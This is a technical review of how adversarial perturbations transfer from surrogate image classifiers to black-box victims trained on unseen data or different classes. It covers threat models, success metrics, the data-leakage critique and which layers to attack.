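# Transfer of adversarial perturbations to black-box classifiers trained on unseen data

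## Classifiers, surrogates and transferred perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small, computed change to an image that makes an image classifier give a wrong answer but that a person would barely notice. Such perturbations can transfer, meaning that one computed on a network the attacker has full access to may also mislead a second network whose parameters the attacker cannot see. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that published tests of transfer mostly pair two networks with overlapping training images and the same list of classes. The attacker's task is different when the second network was trained on other images and sorts them into other classes, for example when the attacker has a classifier of everyday objects and wants to mislead a classifier of bird species.

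### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a colour image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, a usual size for networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection, has 150,528 numbers. We write x for the image's array of numbers and K for the number of classes the classifier can output.

A convolutional network, the most common kind in this literature, processes the array in layers. Each layer slides small filters across the grid, and each filter produces a new grid that records how strongly its pattern occurs at every position. Together, these grids form the layer's feature map. In *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025) write the feature map of layer l as f_l(x), an array with h × w positions and c channels, one per filter. The grids become coarser with depth, and in ResNet-50, a widely used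 50-layer network, they shrink from 56 × 56 positions to 28 × 28, then 14 × 14, then 7 × 7. At 14 × 14, each position corresponds to a patch of the image 16 pixels wide and also draws on the area around it.

The last layer turns the final feature map into K numbers, the logits f(x), one for each class. The predicted label is the class with the largest logit. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an image logits of 4.1 for cat, 3.8 for dog and −2.0 for truck. The label is "cat", and any change to the pixels that raises the dog logit by 0.4 without changing the others makes it "dog". Many papers convert the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives "cat" about 57% here and never changes the order of the classes. If two classifiers have different lists of classes, their logits do not correspond entry by entry and often differ in number.

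### The perturbation and the attacker's aim

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines the perturbation δ as the difference between the altered image and the original image x, so the altered image is x + δ. The perturbation budget ε caps the change to every pixel value, usually written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 lets each of the image's 150,528 values move up or down by at most 16, about 6% of the range. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred attacks, treats 16/255 as common practice. Budgets of 10/255 and 32/255 are also used, and results at different budgets are not comparable.

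An untargeted attack succeeds if the label of x + δ is anything except the correct class y, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the label is a class t that the attacker chose in advance. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) notes that a targeted perturbation may push a second network to a class other than y or t. The perturbation then succeeds as an untargeted attack but fails as a targeted one.

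The surrogate is the network on which the attacker computes δ, and the victim is the network under attack. An attack is white-box if the attacker can read the victim's parameters and black-box if not. In some black-box attacks, the attacker sends the victim many trial images and adjusts the perturbation based on the victim's outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker sends no trial images, finishing the perturbation on the surrogate before submitting the altered image to the victim. The term "black-box" does not specify what the attacker knows about the victim's training data.

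### Two ways to compute a perturbation

The first method works on one image at a time. The attacker picks a loss, a number that grows as the surrogate's answer gets worse, and computes its gradient with respect to the pixels. The gradient gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss. The attacker moves every value a small step α in that direction, clips the result so that no value strays more than ε from the original, and repeats:

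x_next = clip( x_current + α · sign(gradient of the loss) )

For a targeted attack, the loss measures the distance from the requested class, and the steps reduce it. Wang and colleagues use α = 1.6/255, with 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) had introduced a single-step version. The whole procedure has to be repeated for every new image.

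The second method trains a network, called the perturbation generator. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017), the generator receives an image and outputs a perturbation. The procedure scales the perturbation to the budget, adds it to the image, clips the sum to valid pixel values and feeds the result to the surrogate. Training updates the generator's weights and keeps the surrogate's fixed. After training, the attacker no longer needs the surrogate and can perturb a new image in milliseconds with one pass through the generator. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) calls the first family of methods optimisation-based and the second generation-based.

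The choice between an iterative attack and a generator affects transfer as well as speed. In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) computed targeted perturbations on a surrogate, the older convolutional network VGG-19, and tested them on a victim, DenseNet-121, trained on the same ImageNet data. An iterative image-by-image attack reached the target class on 95.67% of images on the surrogate and 0.31% on the victim. The generator of Poursaeed and colleagues reached it on 98.23% on the surrogate and 16.19% on the victim. Near-perfect success on the surrogate is therefore weak evidence of success on another network, even one with the same training data and classes.

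### The first observation of transfer

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported that adversarial perturbations transfer between networks. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label, without limiting its size, and then fed the altered images to other networks.

One of their experiments tested whether the effect depended on the training images. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves with no image in common, then trained two networks with different layer sizes on the first half and one network on the second. Using one first-half network as the surrogate, they computed perturbations of the test images that fooled it every time. The other first-half network mislabelled 26.2% of the perturbed images. The second-half network, which had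 the same layer sizes as the surrogate, mislabelled 5.9%. Random noise of about the same strength produced 2.4% errors on that network, so the perturbations did transfer to it, but weakly.

Szegedy and colleagues then enlarged the perturbations by about 40% on average. Errors on the second-half network rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same strength. The smallest perturbation that fools a surrogate only just moves the image across that network's boundary between two classes, which may be why a modest enlargement made so much difference. The enlarged perturbations transferred from the second half to the first caused 27% errors on the network with the same layer sizes. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the images remain hard for networks trained on disjoint data, "although their effectiveness decreases considerably".

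The two halves still came from one collection and shared the same ten digit classes, so the test did not cover transfer between classes as different as digits and aircraft. Jalwana and colleagues list it as a test with separate data but overlapping labels. Goodfellow and colleagues offered an early explanation of the result, attributing it to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks.

### Measures of success

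Papers on transfer measure success in different ways, and sometimes use the same name for different measures. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, a study of single patterns that work on most images, used "fooling ratio" for the share of images whose label changes, whether or not the original label was right. Wang and colleagues count the altered images whose label differs from the true one. Gu and colleagues' survey defines "fooling rate" both as the share of images that the victim mislabels and as the share that it mislabels among those that fooled the surrogate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, report adversarial accuracy, the share of altered images that the victim still labels correctly, so a low figure means a strong attack. Jalwana and colleagues report how much the attack reduces accuracy.

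These measures can differ widely, as a hypothetical set of 100 images shows. The victim labels 80 images correctly before the attack. After the attack, it still labels 50 of those correctly but mislabels the other 30. Of the 20 images it mislabeled before the attack, 10 keep the same wrong label, 6 get a different wrong label and 4 get the correct label by chance. The perturbations fool the surrogate on 90 of the 100 images, which include 45 of the victim's 46 errors after the attack. The attacker's target label is "tractor", and 5 of the 100 images actually show tractors. The victim labels 12 of the altered images "tractor", including 4 that do show tractors.

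| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial accuracy | 54 of 100 still correct | 54% |
| Accuracy drop | 80 minus 54 | 26 points |
| Fooling rate, as changed labels | 30 + 6 + 4 of 100 | 40% |
| Fooling rate, as wrong labels | 46 of 100 | 46% |
| Fooling rate, among images that fooled the surrogate | 45 of 90 | 50% |
| Targeted success, all images | 12 of 100 | 12% |
| Targeted success, tractors left out | 8 of 95 | 8.4% |

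The same untargeted effect can be reported as 26, 40, 46 or 50, depending on the measure. Of the 46 wrong labels, 16 are for images that the victim classifier misclassified before the perturbation was added.

Random noise also changes labels, so an untargeted result means little unless it is compared with noise. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) trained a generator on paintings, with a chest X-ray network as the surrogate, and tested it on ImageNet classifiers. At a budget of 10/255, it changed 47.12% of VGG-19's labels, while Gaussian noise changed 23.59%. A generator trained on chest X-rays changed 22.00% of ResNet-50's labels, compared with 18.06% for noise. At a budget of 32/255, noise alone changed 61.07% of VGG-19's labels.

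### The chance rate for targeted attacks

The baseline rate of targeted success, averaged over all images and target classes, is 1/K, where K is the number of classes. Suppose a tester perturbs each image K times, targeting each class once, and the victim gives that image the same label every time. That label matches exactly one of the K targets, so each image contributes one success in K attempts.

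The average baseline is 1/K even if the victim assigns its labels unevenly. If a victim labels every altered image "tractor", the success rate is 100% when the target class is "tractor" and 0% for every other class, which still averages to 1/K. This holds only when the average covers all the classes. Naseer et al. (2021) average over 10 or 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the baseline for such a subset can be well above or below 1/K.

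Many tests leave out images that already belong to the requested class, since a correct answer on a tractor is no achievement for an attack that asks for "tractor". This changes the baseline. Each image now meets K − 1 requests, all of them for wrong classes. If the victim labels the image correctly, none of the requests succeeds. If the victim mislabels it, exactly one does. With e for the share of altered images that the victim mislabels, and equally many test images in each class, the baseline becomes

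e / (K − 1)

For ten classes and an error rate of 46%, the new baseline is 5.1% instead of 10%. The two baselines are equal only when the victim's accuracy has fallen to 1/K, and the new one can never exceed 1/(K − 1). With 1,000 classes, both are so close to zero that the difference seldom matters, but with ten it can change how a result is interpreted.

Gonçalves and colleagues request a class different from the image's own. With VGG-19 as the surrogate and a ten-class victim, they report targeted success of 4.60% for an earlier method called GAKer and 9.93% for another called CGNC. The GAKer figure is below 1/K, but a victim that mislabelled 41% of the altered images without regard to the request would produce it. The CGNC figure would require an error rate of about 89%, or a test that had kept images of the requested class after all. Gonçalves and colleagues give no untargeted error rates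 for these victims, so we cannot tell which explanation is correct from these figures alone.

### The datasets

The experiments repeatedly use nine image datasets. Zhang and colleagues divide seven of them into coarse-grained sets, whose classes are clearly different, and fine-grained sets, whose classes are close variants of one kind of thing. The percentages are chance rates, 1/K for K classes, before any exclusion.

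- ImageNet contains photographs of objects and animals in 1,000 classes (0.1%), and most surrogates in this literature learned from it.
- Places365 contains photographs of scenes, such as kitchens and beaches, in 365 classes (0.27%).
- CUB-200-2011 is a fine-grained set of 200 bird species (0.5%).
- Stanford Cars is a fine-grained set of 196 car models (0.51%).
- FGVC Aircraft is a fine-grained set of 100 aircraft variants (1%).
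- CIFAR-10 consists of coarse-grained images of animals and vehicles, only 32 × 32 pixels in size, in 10 classes (10%).
- CIFAR-100 has images of the same small size in 100 classes (1%).
- STL-10 has 10 classes much like those of CIFAR-10 (10%), at 96 × 96 pixels.
- SVHN consists of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, in 10 classes (10%), also at 32 × 32 pixels.

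## What an attacker may know about the victim's data

Researchers have used "black-box" for attackers who cannot read the victim's parameters but otherwise have almost opposite knowledge. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) describes an attacker who knows neither the victim's architecture nor its training data, but can send it images and read the labels it returns. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) defines a black-box attacker who knows the architecture and training procedure and can collect images like those the victim was trained on, but cannot query it.

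Apart from the parameters, there are seven things an attacker may know:

- the architecture, meaning the number, type and size of the victim's layers
- query answers, which may be bare labels or scores for some or all classes
- the training images themselves
- the data distribution, in the sense that the attacker can collect fresh images of the same kind from the same source
- the class list, meaning the names of the K classes the victim can output
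- the pretrained backbone, a published network from which the victim's owner started training
- examples of the desired class, in a targeted attack

An attacker can know some of these things about the victim without knowing the others. A company may publish the list of bird species its app recognises but keep its training photographs private. Another may name the public backbone it used but not disclose its classes.

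### A ladder of data access

Knowledge of the data can be ordered from strongest to weakest. Suppose the victim sorts photographs into 200 bird species.

1. Same training set: the attacker trains the surrogate on the photographs the victim learned from, or downloads a network that someone else trained on them.
2. Same distribution: the attacker has other photographs of the 200 species from the same collection.
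3. Shared labels: the attacker has pictures of the same 200 species from a different source, such as a field guide.
4. Disjoint labels: the attacker has photographs of furniture, sorted into classes of furniture.

The victim's training data are unseen in every case except the first, so "unseen data" can describe a surrogate and victim with the same classes or different ones. The difference matters most for targeted attacks. If the classes are the same, the surrogate has a logit for each of the victim's classes, and the attacker can target "indigo bunting" by raising that class's logit, which a surrogate trained to classify furniture doesn't have.

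The ladder ranks attackers only by what they know about the victim's data, and an attacker can make up for missing data by querying the victim. Papernot and colleagues' attacker has no access to the training set, but uses the labels the victim returns to train a surrogate that imitates it.

### Formal definitions

Tramèr and colleagues write the training of a victim h as

h ← train(H, X_train, Y_train, r)

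Here H is the architecture, X_train and Y_train are images and labels from a data distribution D, and r stands for the random choices in training. Tramèr and colleagues' white-box attacker knows every term of this expression and the parameters of h. The non-interactive black-box attacker knows only the training procedure and H, but can draw samples from D and train a surrogate on them for a transfer attack. The interactive black-box attacker can also query the victim for labels, choosing each query based on earlier answers. Tramèr and colleagues give both black-box attackers the training procedure so that they know of any defence built into it.

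By this definition, a non-interactive attacker has same-distribution access. The attackers in the paper's experiments have more access, because their surrogates were trained on the victim's own X_train and Y_train. Tramèr and colleagues call these attackers "slightly *stronger*" than the definition. The advantage can be large. In the MNIST experiment of Szegedy and colleagues, the smallest perturbations caused over four times as many errors on the network that shared the surrogate's training images as on the one that did not.

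*Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) defines a setting called NoBox, in which the attacker knows a family of classifiers F that contains the victim and has a reference dataset "similar" to the victim's training data. The attacker can train a representative classifier from F, which can be as narrow as the victim itself or as broad as all DenseNets. It cannot query the victim and need not have the victim's exact training set. Bose and colleagues point out that earlier transfer attacks made a stronger assumption, since they computed perturbations on a network trained on the victim's dataset.

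The definition does not specify how similar the reference dataset must be to the victim's data. Bose and colleagues give the example of sampling both from the same distribution, and their method trains the representative classifier to label the reference images correctly. An attacker with only pictures of furniture could not do that for a bird classifier, so in practice the method needs the victim's class list.

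### The no-box setting

Other authors use "no-box" for a much more limited attacker. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li (2020) assumes that the attacker cannot query the victim model, has no information about it or access to its training set, and has only a few tens of examples from its problem domain. Li uses these examples to train auto-encoders, networks that learn to reconstruct images, and computes the perturbations on the auto-encoders. The perturbed images cut the average accuracy of Clarifai's commercial celebrity-recognition service to 15.40%. Perturbations computed on a ready-made face-recognition network were about as effective.

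In *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) define the setting as one in which the attacker has neither the victim's training data nor its outputs, only some samples that the victim very probably classifies correctly. They add that the samples must be few. An attacker with as many images as the victim was trained on could train a nearly equivalent surrogate, so withholding the training set would do little to limit the attack.

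An attacker who holds the second half of MNIST and attacks a network trained on the first half fits Bose and colleagues' NoBox setting, because the attacker's 30,000 images come from the same distribution as the network's training data. Sun and colleagues' reasoning excludes this attacker for having too many images.

Sun and colleagues' own attack needs very few images because it uses only the surrogate's early layers, which a network can learn from a small sample. With one image per category, they report a success rate only about 3% below that of attacks with the complete training data. This result is for untargeted attacks with a large perturbation budget, a tenth of the pixel range (about 25/255), and it concerns how much data the attacker needs. The attacker's samples still come from classes the victim recognises, and in the main version of the attack they are labelled. An attacker can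 therefore satisfy the no-box definition and still know what the victim's classes look like.

### The taxonomy of black-box attacks

The most systematic attempt to sort these assumptions comes from Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a "systematization of knowledge" paper that covers 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers published between 2014 and 2023. It classifies each attack along four dimensions:

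| Dimension | Values, from least to most knowledge |
|---|---|
| Query access | none; interactive |
| Feedback from the victim | label only; scores for the top k classes; scores for all classes |
| Quality of the attacker's own data | no overlap; partial overlap; complete overlap |
| Quantity of the attacker's own data | too little to train a useful model; enough |

"Overlap" refers to the distributions of images and labels. Images overlap if both datasets contain, for example, dogs, even under different labels. Labels overlap if the class lists do. Complete overlap covers both the victim's actual training set and fresh samples from its distribution, so the taxonomy merges the top two steps of the ladder. Disjoint labels can count as no overlap or partial overlap, depending on the images. For example, a surrogate's ImageNet training data includes many trucks and dogs under more specific names,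 while a CIFAR-10 victim has classes called "truck" and "dog". The same surrogate has much less in common with a victim trained on house numbers.

When an attacker only downloads a pretrained surrogate, Suya and colleagues set data quantity to zero and judge data quality by the surrogate's training data. An attacker who downloads one ImageNet network to attack another therefore counts as having complete overlap with the victim's training data, despite collecting no images.

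Suya and colleagues' table divides the four dimensions into 24 combinations, and they found no published attack for 12 of them. In eight of those 12, the attacker has plenty of data that overlaps the victim's partly or not at all. They call this "perhaps the most relevant practical scenario", since anyone can gather large numbers of roughly similar images but few can sample from a private collection. Their example is an attacker who uses ImageNet against a medical classifier. Some combinations may be empty because the table lists several attacks that train a perturbation generator under insufficient data, even though a generator may learn from tens of thousands of images.

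### Placing four attacks

An attack's place on the ladder depends on the surrogate's training data, the generator's training data or any examples of the desired class, whichever is closest to the victim's data. The image that the attacker wants to alter does not count, because it belongs to the victim's domain in every attack. Bose and colleagues treat access to it as part of the task.

| Attack | Data behind the attack | Victim | Place |
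|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | the victim's own training set | ImageNet network of another architecture | same training set |
| Sun and colleagues | a few labelled test images | ImageNet network | same distribution |
| Li, celebrity test | tens of images from the same domain | Clarifai's service | shared labels, probably |
| Gonçalves and colleagues, digit test | ImageNet images and an ImageNet surrogate | SVHN network | disjoint labels |

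Li's attack is hard to classify because Clarifai's training photographs are private. The drop in accuracy implies that the service could recognize the people in the test images, which suggests that the attacker's data and Clarifai's shared labels. But nobody outside the company can say how closely the attacker's images resembled Clarifai's.

Gonçalves and colleagues' attacker builds the attack without any images of digits but needs one to launch it. Their generator takes an image of the desired class as a second input, so an attacker who wants the victim to classify an image as a 7 has to supply a picture of a 7. The attacker therefore needs some knowledge of the victim's classes, even though the labels used to build the attack don't overlap with the victim's.

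### Two meanings of "cross-domain"

An attack that trains a generator uses two sets of training data, one for the generator and one for the surrogate. Authors have called such attacks "cross-domain" in two situations. In the first, the generator is trained on images from a different domain than the victim's training data, such as paintings, while the surrogate is trained on the victim's own dataset. In the second, both the generator and the surrogate are trained on data from outside the victim's domain.

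*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* contains both kinds of experiment. One generator learned from paintings with an ImageNet network, ResNet-152, as its surrogate. It changed 85.88% of the labels of VGG-19, another ImageNet network, at a budget of 10/255. With the chest X-ray network ChexNet as the surrogate, the figure was only 47.12%. The paintings, victim and budget were the same, but the first generator had access through its surrogate to what ImageNet teaches a network. (The surrogates also differed in architecture, so the data may not explain the whole gap.)

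In the paper's "black-box" setting, the attacker has a network pretrained on the same distribution as the victim. In its "cross-domain black-box" setting, the attacker has no such network and knows neither the victim's label space nor its training distribution. The table captions follow these definitions and label only the ChexNet experiments as cross-domain.

In the tables, success rates near 99% occur only where the surrogate is an ImageNet network. The abstract omits this condition when it states that a generator trained on paintings, cartoons or medical images can fool an ImageNet classifier with success "as high as ∼99%" at a budget of 10/255. With ChexNet as the surrogate, the highest rate at that budget is 48.47%, from a generator trained on comics, and the generator trained on chest X-rays reaches at most 40.81%.

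### The data-leakage charge

Gonçalves and colleagues argue that earlier cross-domain targeted attacks suffer from data leakage. They cite five papers and discuss three methods by name:

- CD-AP, the method of *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*
- TTP, the targeted generator of Naseer and colleagues
- CGNC, from *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* by Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024)

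According to Gonçalves and colleagues, these generators may learn from images outside the victim's dataset, but their training loss comes from a surrogate pretrained on that dataset, which is supposedly unknown to the attacker. The surrogate's gradients therefore carry information about the victim's data to the generator.

The training objective of CGNC shows how this happens. The generator G receives an image x and a requested class c, and training adjusts its weights to minimise the average of

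L( f(x + G(x, c)), c )

where f is the surrogate and L is the cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the surrogate's probability for class c rises. The images x need no labels. The generator learns about class c partly from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, which encodes the phrase "a photo of a" followed by the class name. But L can only be computed if the surrogate has an output for c, so the surrogate must already have learned that class. Fang and colleagues state their aim accordingly: an unseen victim should choose c from the same class list. What they claim is success against an unseen model, and the formulation assumes shared labels from the start.

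TTP is a more complicated case. Naseer and colleagues describe black-box transfer as a setting where the victim's architecture and training mechanism are unknown. They also claim that their method is "independent of the source or target domain labels" and that the generator can learn from paintings. TTP trains the generator to make the surrogate's outputs for perturbed images resemble its outputs for real images of the target class, rather than to raise one logit. For each target class, Naseer and colleagues took 1,300 images from the ImageNet training set and discarded the labels.

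TTP's loss does not use labels, but someone must know which 1,300 images show fire trucks before the generator can learn to imitate them. When the surrogate is an ordinary ImageNet classifier, TTP compares its 1,000 class scores, which the classifier learned to produce from labels. Naseer and colleagues also allow surrogates trained without labels, but someone must still know which images show the target class.

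Gonçalves and colleagues are right that CD-AP, TTP and CGNC all ran targeted attacks with a surrogate trained on the victim's classes, but they overstate some details. They write that CD-AP uses ground-truth labels, whereas the CD-AP paper says its generator does not necessarily need them. They also write that TTP and CGNC use all the images of the unknown dataset. TTP's generator was trained on 50,000 random ImageNet images and 1,300 for each target class, out of a training set of about 1.2 million. This is roughly all the images in each target class but a small part of the full dataset.

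Whether "leakage" is the right word depends on what each paper said its attacker lacked. It fits the abstract of the CD-AP paper, which supports a claim about entirely different domains with a success rate obtained using ImageNet surrogates. It fits CGNC and TTP less well, because they state that the attacker doesn't know the victim model, which is consistent with using a surrogate trained on the same dataset.

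One of Gonçalves and colleagues' experiments has a milder form of the same problem. They trained their generator on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 800, which they call unseen. But the surrogate that supplied the training loss was an ImageNet classifier with all 1,000 classes, so the 800 were new only to the generator. Their tests on seven other datasets, including SVHN, avoid this problem because neither the generator nor the surrogate had been trained on the victim's dataset. Even there, a related problem would arise if the victim and surrogate shared a pretrained backbone.

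### What same-dataset tests measure

The older tests had a good reason to train the surrogate and the victim on the same data. An experimenter who wants to know whether a perturbation transfers from one architecture to another should change only the architecture. If the data changed too, either change could explain a failure. Tramèr and colleagues always gave the surrogate a different architecture from the victim's, so their results on the same training data measure transfer between architectures.

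Assuming that the attacker has the victim's own training set is also useful for testing defences, because such an attacker is harder to withstand than one without it. The assumption can be realistic, since some deployed classifiers are trained on public datasets, which Suya and colleagues give as an example of complete overlap between the attacker's data and the victim's.

Tests in which every surrogate–victim pair shares training images and a class list cannot show how much of the attack's success depends on that shared data, because they include no pair without it for comparison.

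Tests on ImageNet may rank attacks in an order that does not hold on other datasets. Fang and colleagues report that, on ImageNet, CGNC improved on earlier multi-target attacks by 21.46% when transferring from ResNet-152 to DenseNet-121. Gonçalves and colleagues trained CGNC on ImageNet and tested it on bird classifiers trained on CUB-200-2011. Its targeted success rate was between 0.51% and 0.54% for every pair of surrogate and victim, barely above the chance rate of 0.5%.

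Measuring the effect of the data requires changing the data while keeping the architectures fixed. The supplement to *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* describes networks suited to this, with VGG-16 and ResNet-50 trained from scratch on each of two disjoint sets of 500 ImageNet classes. It uses these networks to compare two losses for training the generator. The paper's own loss, which also takes into account the surrogate's response to the clean image, transferred to unseen classes better than cross-entropy. Although the two sets share no classes, both come from a single collection of photographs, so the change in data is still milder than the one from ImageNet to house numbers.

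## Class-agnostic features and where they lie in a network

A surrogate trained on photographs of furniture has no logit for "indigo bunting", but its intermediate layers still respond to a picture of one. Some channels respond to the blue, others to the edge of a wing or the fine repeated pattern of the feathers. An attacker can measure the distance between the responses to two images without using class labels.

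A class-agnostic feature is an internal response to image content that can be computed and compared without a list of classes. A simple test is to delete the network's last layer, which also removes the class list. The feature map f_l(x) of any earlier layer can still be computed, because it depends only on the pixels and the remaining weights, but the logits cannot. An attacker can measure the distance between two sets of logits without using labels, as TTP does, but each logit is still defined by a class on the list.

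### Three hard cases

A feature is class-agnostic if someone can use it without class labels, even if labels shaped it during training. Suppose a network learned to detect fur because its training labels included many breeds of dog. After training, the fur channel outputs a number for every position of any image, including a picture of a bear or a carpet, and reading that number doesn't require the dog labels.

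A car classifier and an aircraft classifier may each have a channel that responds to wheels. Both channels are class-agnostic, but they are at different places in different networks and have different scales, so their values are not directly comparable. The attacker compares the surrogate's responses to two images and hopes the victim has a similar detector. Even if it does, disturbing its response to wheels will have little effect on an aircraft classifier that distinguishes aircraft models by their windows.

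A unit in a late layer may respond to a single breed, such as the pug. It passes the deletion test, but it behaves almost like a logit for "pug" and stays near zero for most other images, so it is of little use for comparing photographs of aircraft. A feature can therefore be class-agnostic and still carry a great deal of information about classes, and experiments can measure how much.

### Related terms

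Several similar terms describe something else:

- A universal perturbation is a single pattern of pixel changes that the attacker adds to every image. An attacker can compute one from the surrogate's class decisions alone.
- A domain-agnostic generator works on images unlike those in its training set. Its training loss may still come from class scores, as in CD-AP.
- A model-agnostic direction is a change to an image that affects networks of different architectures in a similar way. If the networks share a class list, it may simply raise the same class's logit in all of them.
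- A robust feature keeps its relation to the correct class under small perturbations, so its definition depends on a class.

### What early, middle and late layers respond to

In *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, Nakka and Salzmann visualised filters at different depths by searching for the input that activates each filter most strongly. Filters near the input responded to colours and edges. Those in the middle responded to textures, which looked alike across architectures and tasks. Filters near the output responded to whole objects and differed more from task to task.

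Features in a convolutional network become more class-specific with depth. An early filter covers only a few pixels, so it can detect little more than an edge or a colour, which almost every photograph contains. Each later layer combines responses from a wider area. The last layers must produce features that separate the training classes, and training does not favour preserving any other information.

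Early features are the most widely shared, but they are hard to exploit. Nakka and Salzmann needed a larger perturbation budget when they trained generators against early layers. Attacks on late layers worked well on the surrogate but transferred poorly to other architectures and data. The middle layers gave the best transfer, and the best layer of a given surrogate did not depend on the victim. Nakka and Salzmann found that layer by trying about five blocks per network, and they do not claim it is optimal.

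The resolution of a "middle" layer varies between networks. For a 224-pixel image, the layer Nakka and Salzmann chose in VGG-16 has 28 × 28 positions, while the one in ResNet-152 has 14 × 14. The choice of layer may also depend on the surrogate's training data. When they used the chest X-ray network ChexNet as the surrogate, they attacked a deeper layer than in the ImageNet version of DenseNet-121, which has the same architecture. At a budget of 10/255, the resulting generators changed an average of 68.5% of the labels of ImageNet networks, compared with 50.0% for CD-AP. Some features learned by the X-ray network's intermediate layers were therefore useful for attacking classifiers of everyday objects.

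Middle layers are still sensitive to the kind of image. Nakka and Salzmann found that paintings activated much the same channels as ImageNet photographs in a middle layer of DenseNet-121, while chest X-rays activated a less similar set. Generators trained on paintings also transferred better to ImageNet networks than those trained on X-rays.

An attack on a whole layer may affect only a small part of it. Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, examined how Nakka and Salzmann's method affected a 512-channel layer of VGG-16. One channel changed strongly and a handful moderately, while 424 (83%) hardly changed. The eight most affected channels all responded to circular textures, and the generator drew a similar circular pattern on every image, much like a universal perturbation. How well such an attack transfers depends on whether the victim also responds to that texture.

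Nakka and Alahi then trained separate generators, each to attack one channel. The generator for the top-ranked channel changed 84.0% of labels on average across 16 convolutional ImageNet networks, compared with 71.5% for the whole-layer attack. They ranked the channels by testing the generators on another ImageNet network, so the result does not show that the same channel would be the best target when the victim network is trained on other data.

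### Layer-by-layer measurements from 2020

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, had earlier measured how the choice of layer affects targeted attacks. They used three networks, all trained on ImageNet. For each layer l and class c under study, they trained a small auxiliary network g to estimate from the feature map whether the image belonged to that class:

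g_{l,c}(f_l(x)) ≈ p(y = c | f_l(x))

The attack searched for a perturbation that raised this probability for the requested class. Its feature maps are class-agnostic, but its objective depends on class labels because the auxiliary networks learned from ImageNet labels. The most successful version also pushed the features away from those of the original image.

The success rate of targeted attacks peaked at an intermediate layer of every surrogate, with ten classes and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The feature-map sizes below follow from the architectures and assume 224-pixel images.

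| Surrogate | Best layer | Map size | Average targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | end of the third dense block | 14 × 14 | 34% |
| ResNet-50 | fifth of six blocks in the third group | 14 × 14 | 18% |
| VGG-19 | sixth of the last eight convolutional layers | 14 × 14 | 2.3% |

For each surrogate, the same layer worked best against both victims. Inkawhich and colleagues then repeated the test with all 1,000 classes for the two better surrogates. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, the attack made VGG-19 predict the target class on 29.0% of images and ResNet-50 on 30.9%. An iterative attack on the logits succeeded on 1.4% and 2.2%, respectively.

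Inkawhich and colleagues measured the probability of the requested class at successive layers to see how a perturbation's effect changed with depth. Perturbations computed at early layers raised this probability at those layers, but the effect faded deeper in the network. They still caused many wrong labels, but not the requested ones. Perturbations computed at the last layers had their largest effect at the end of the surrogate, but not necessarily at the end of the victim. Those computed at the best layer raised the probability throughout both networks.

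They also measured how well each layer separated the classes. They counted the small perturbation steps needed to make an auxiliary network 99.9% confident that an image belonged to another class, then subtracted the steps needed for the image's own class. The difference was positive at every layer, so even features close to the input carried some class information. VGG-19 separated the classes least and DenseNet-121 generally separated them most, which matches their order as surrogates.

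Finally, Inkawhich and colleagues compared the class probabilities at each layer with the surrogate's own output. Agreement rose sharply after the best layer, which they suggest marks a transition from features specific to the task and data to features specific to one model.

That interpretation fits an experiment in which all the networks learned the same classes from the same photographs. Features specific to ImageNet help in attacking another ImageNet network, but they could hinder an attack on a classifier of house numbers. The best layers in this experiment were highly class-specific, so the results do not show that features with less class information transfer better.

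### The layer test on ResNet-50

Gonçalves and colleagues compared layers using a label-free objective that makes the altered image's feature map more like that of an example image from the target class. They trained a separate generator on each block of ResNet-50 and one on its logits, then tested the generators with the 800 held-out ImageNet classes as targets.

Blocks with 14 × 14 feature maps gave the highest targeted success, and did not differ significantly from one another. Shallower blocks, 7 × 7 maps and logits did worse. Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that shallow layers have not extracted enough to distinguish the images, while the deepest layers are biased towards the surrogate's dataset and classes.

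Another of their measurements is consistent with such a bias. They perturbed images from only the 800 held-out classes and measured how many of the victims' wrong labels were among the 200 classes used to train the generator. The share was about 30% with CGNC and GAKer, which rely on logits or features from the surrogate's final layers. Random noise gave about 20%, which is also those classes' share of the full list, and Gonçalves and colleagues' own method gave a similar figure to noise. The three methods differ in other ways too, so the choice of layer may not account for the whole difference.

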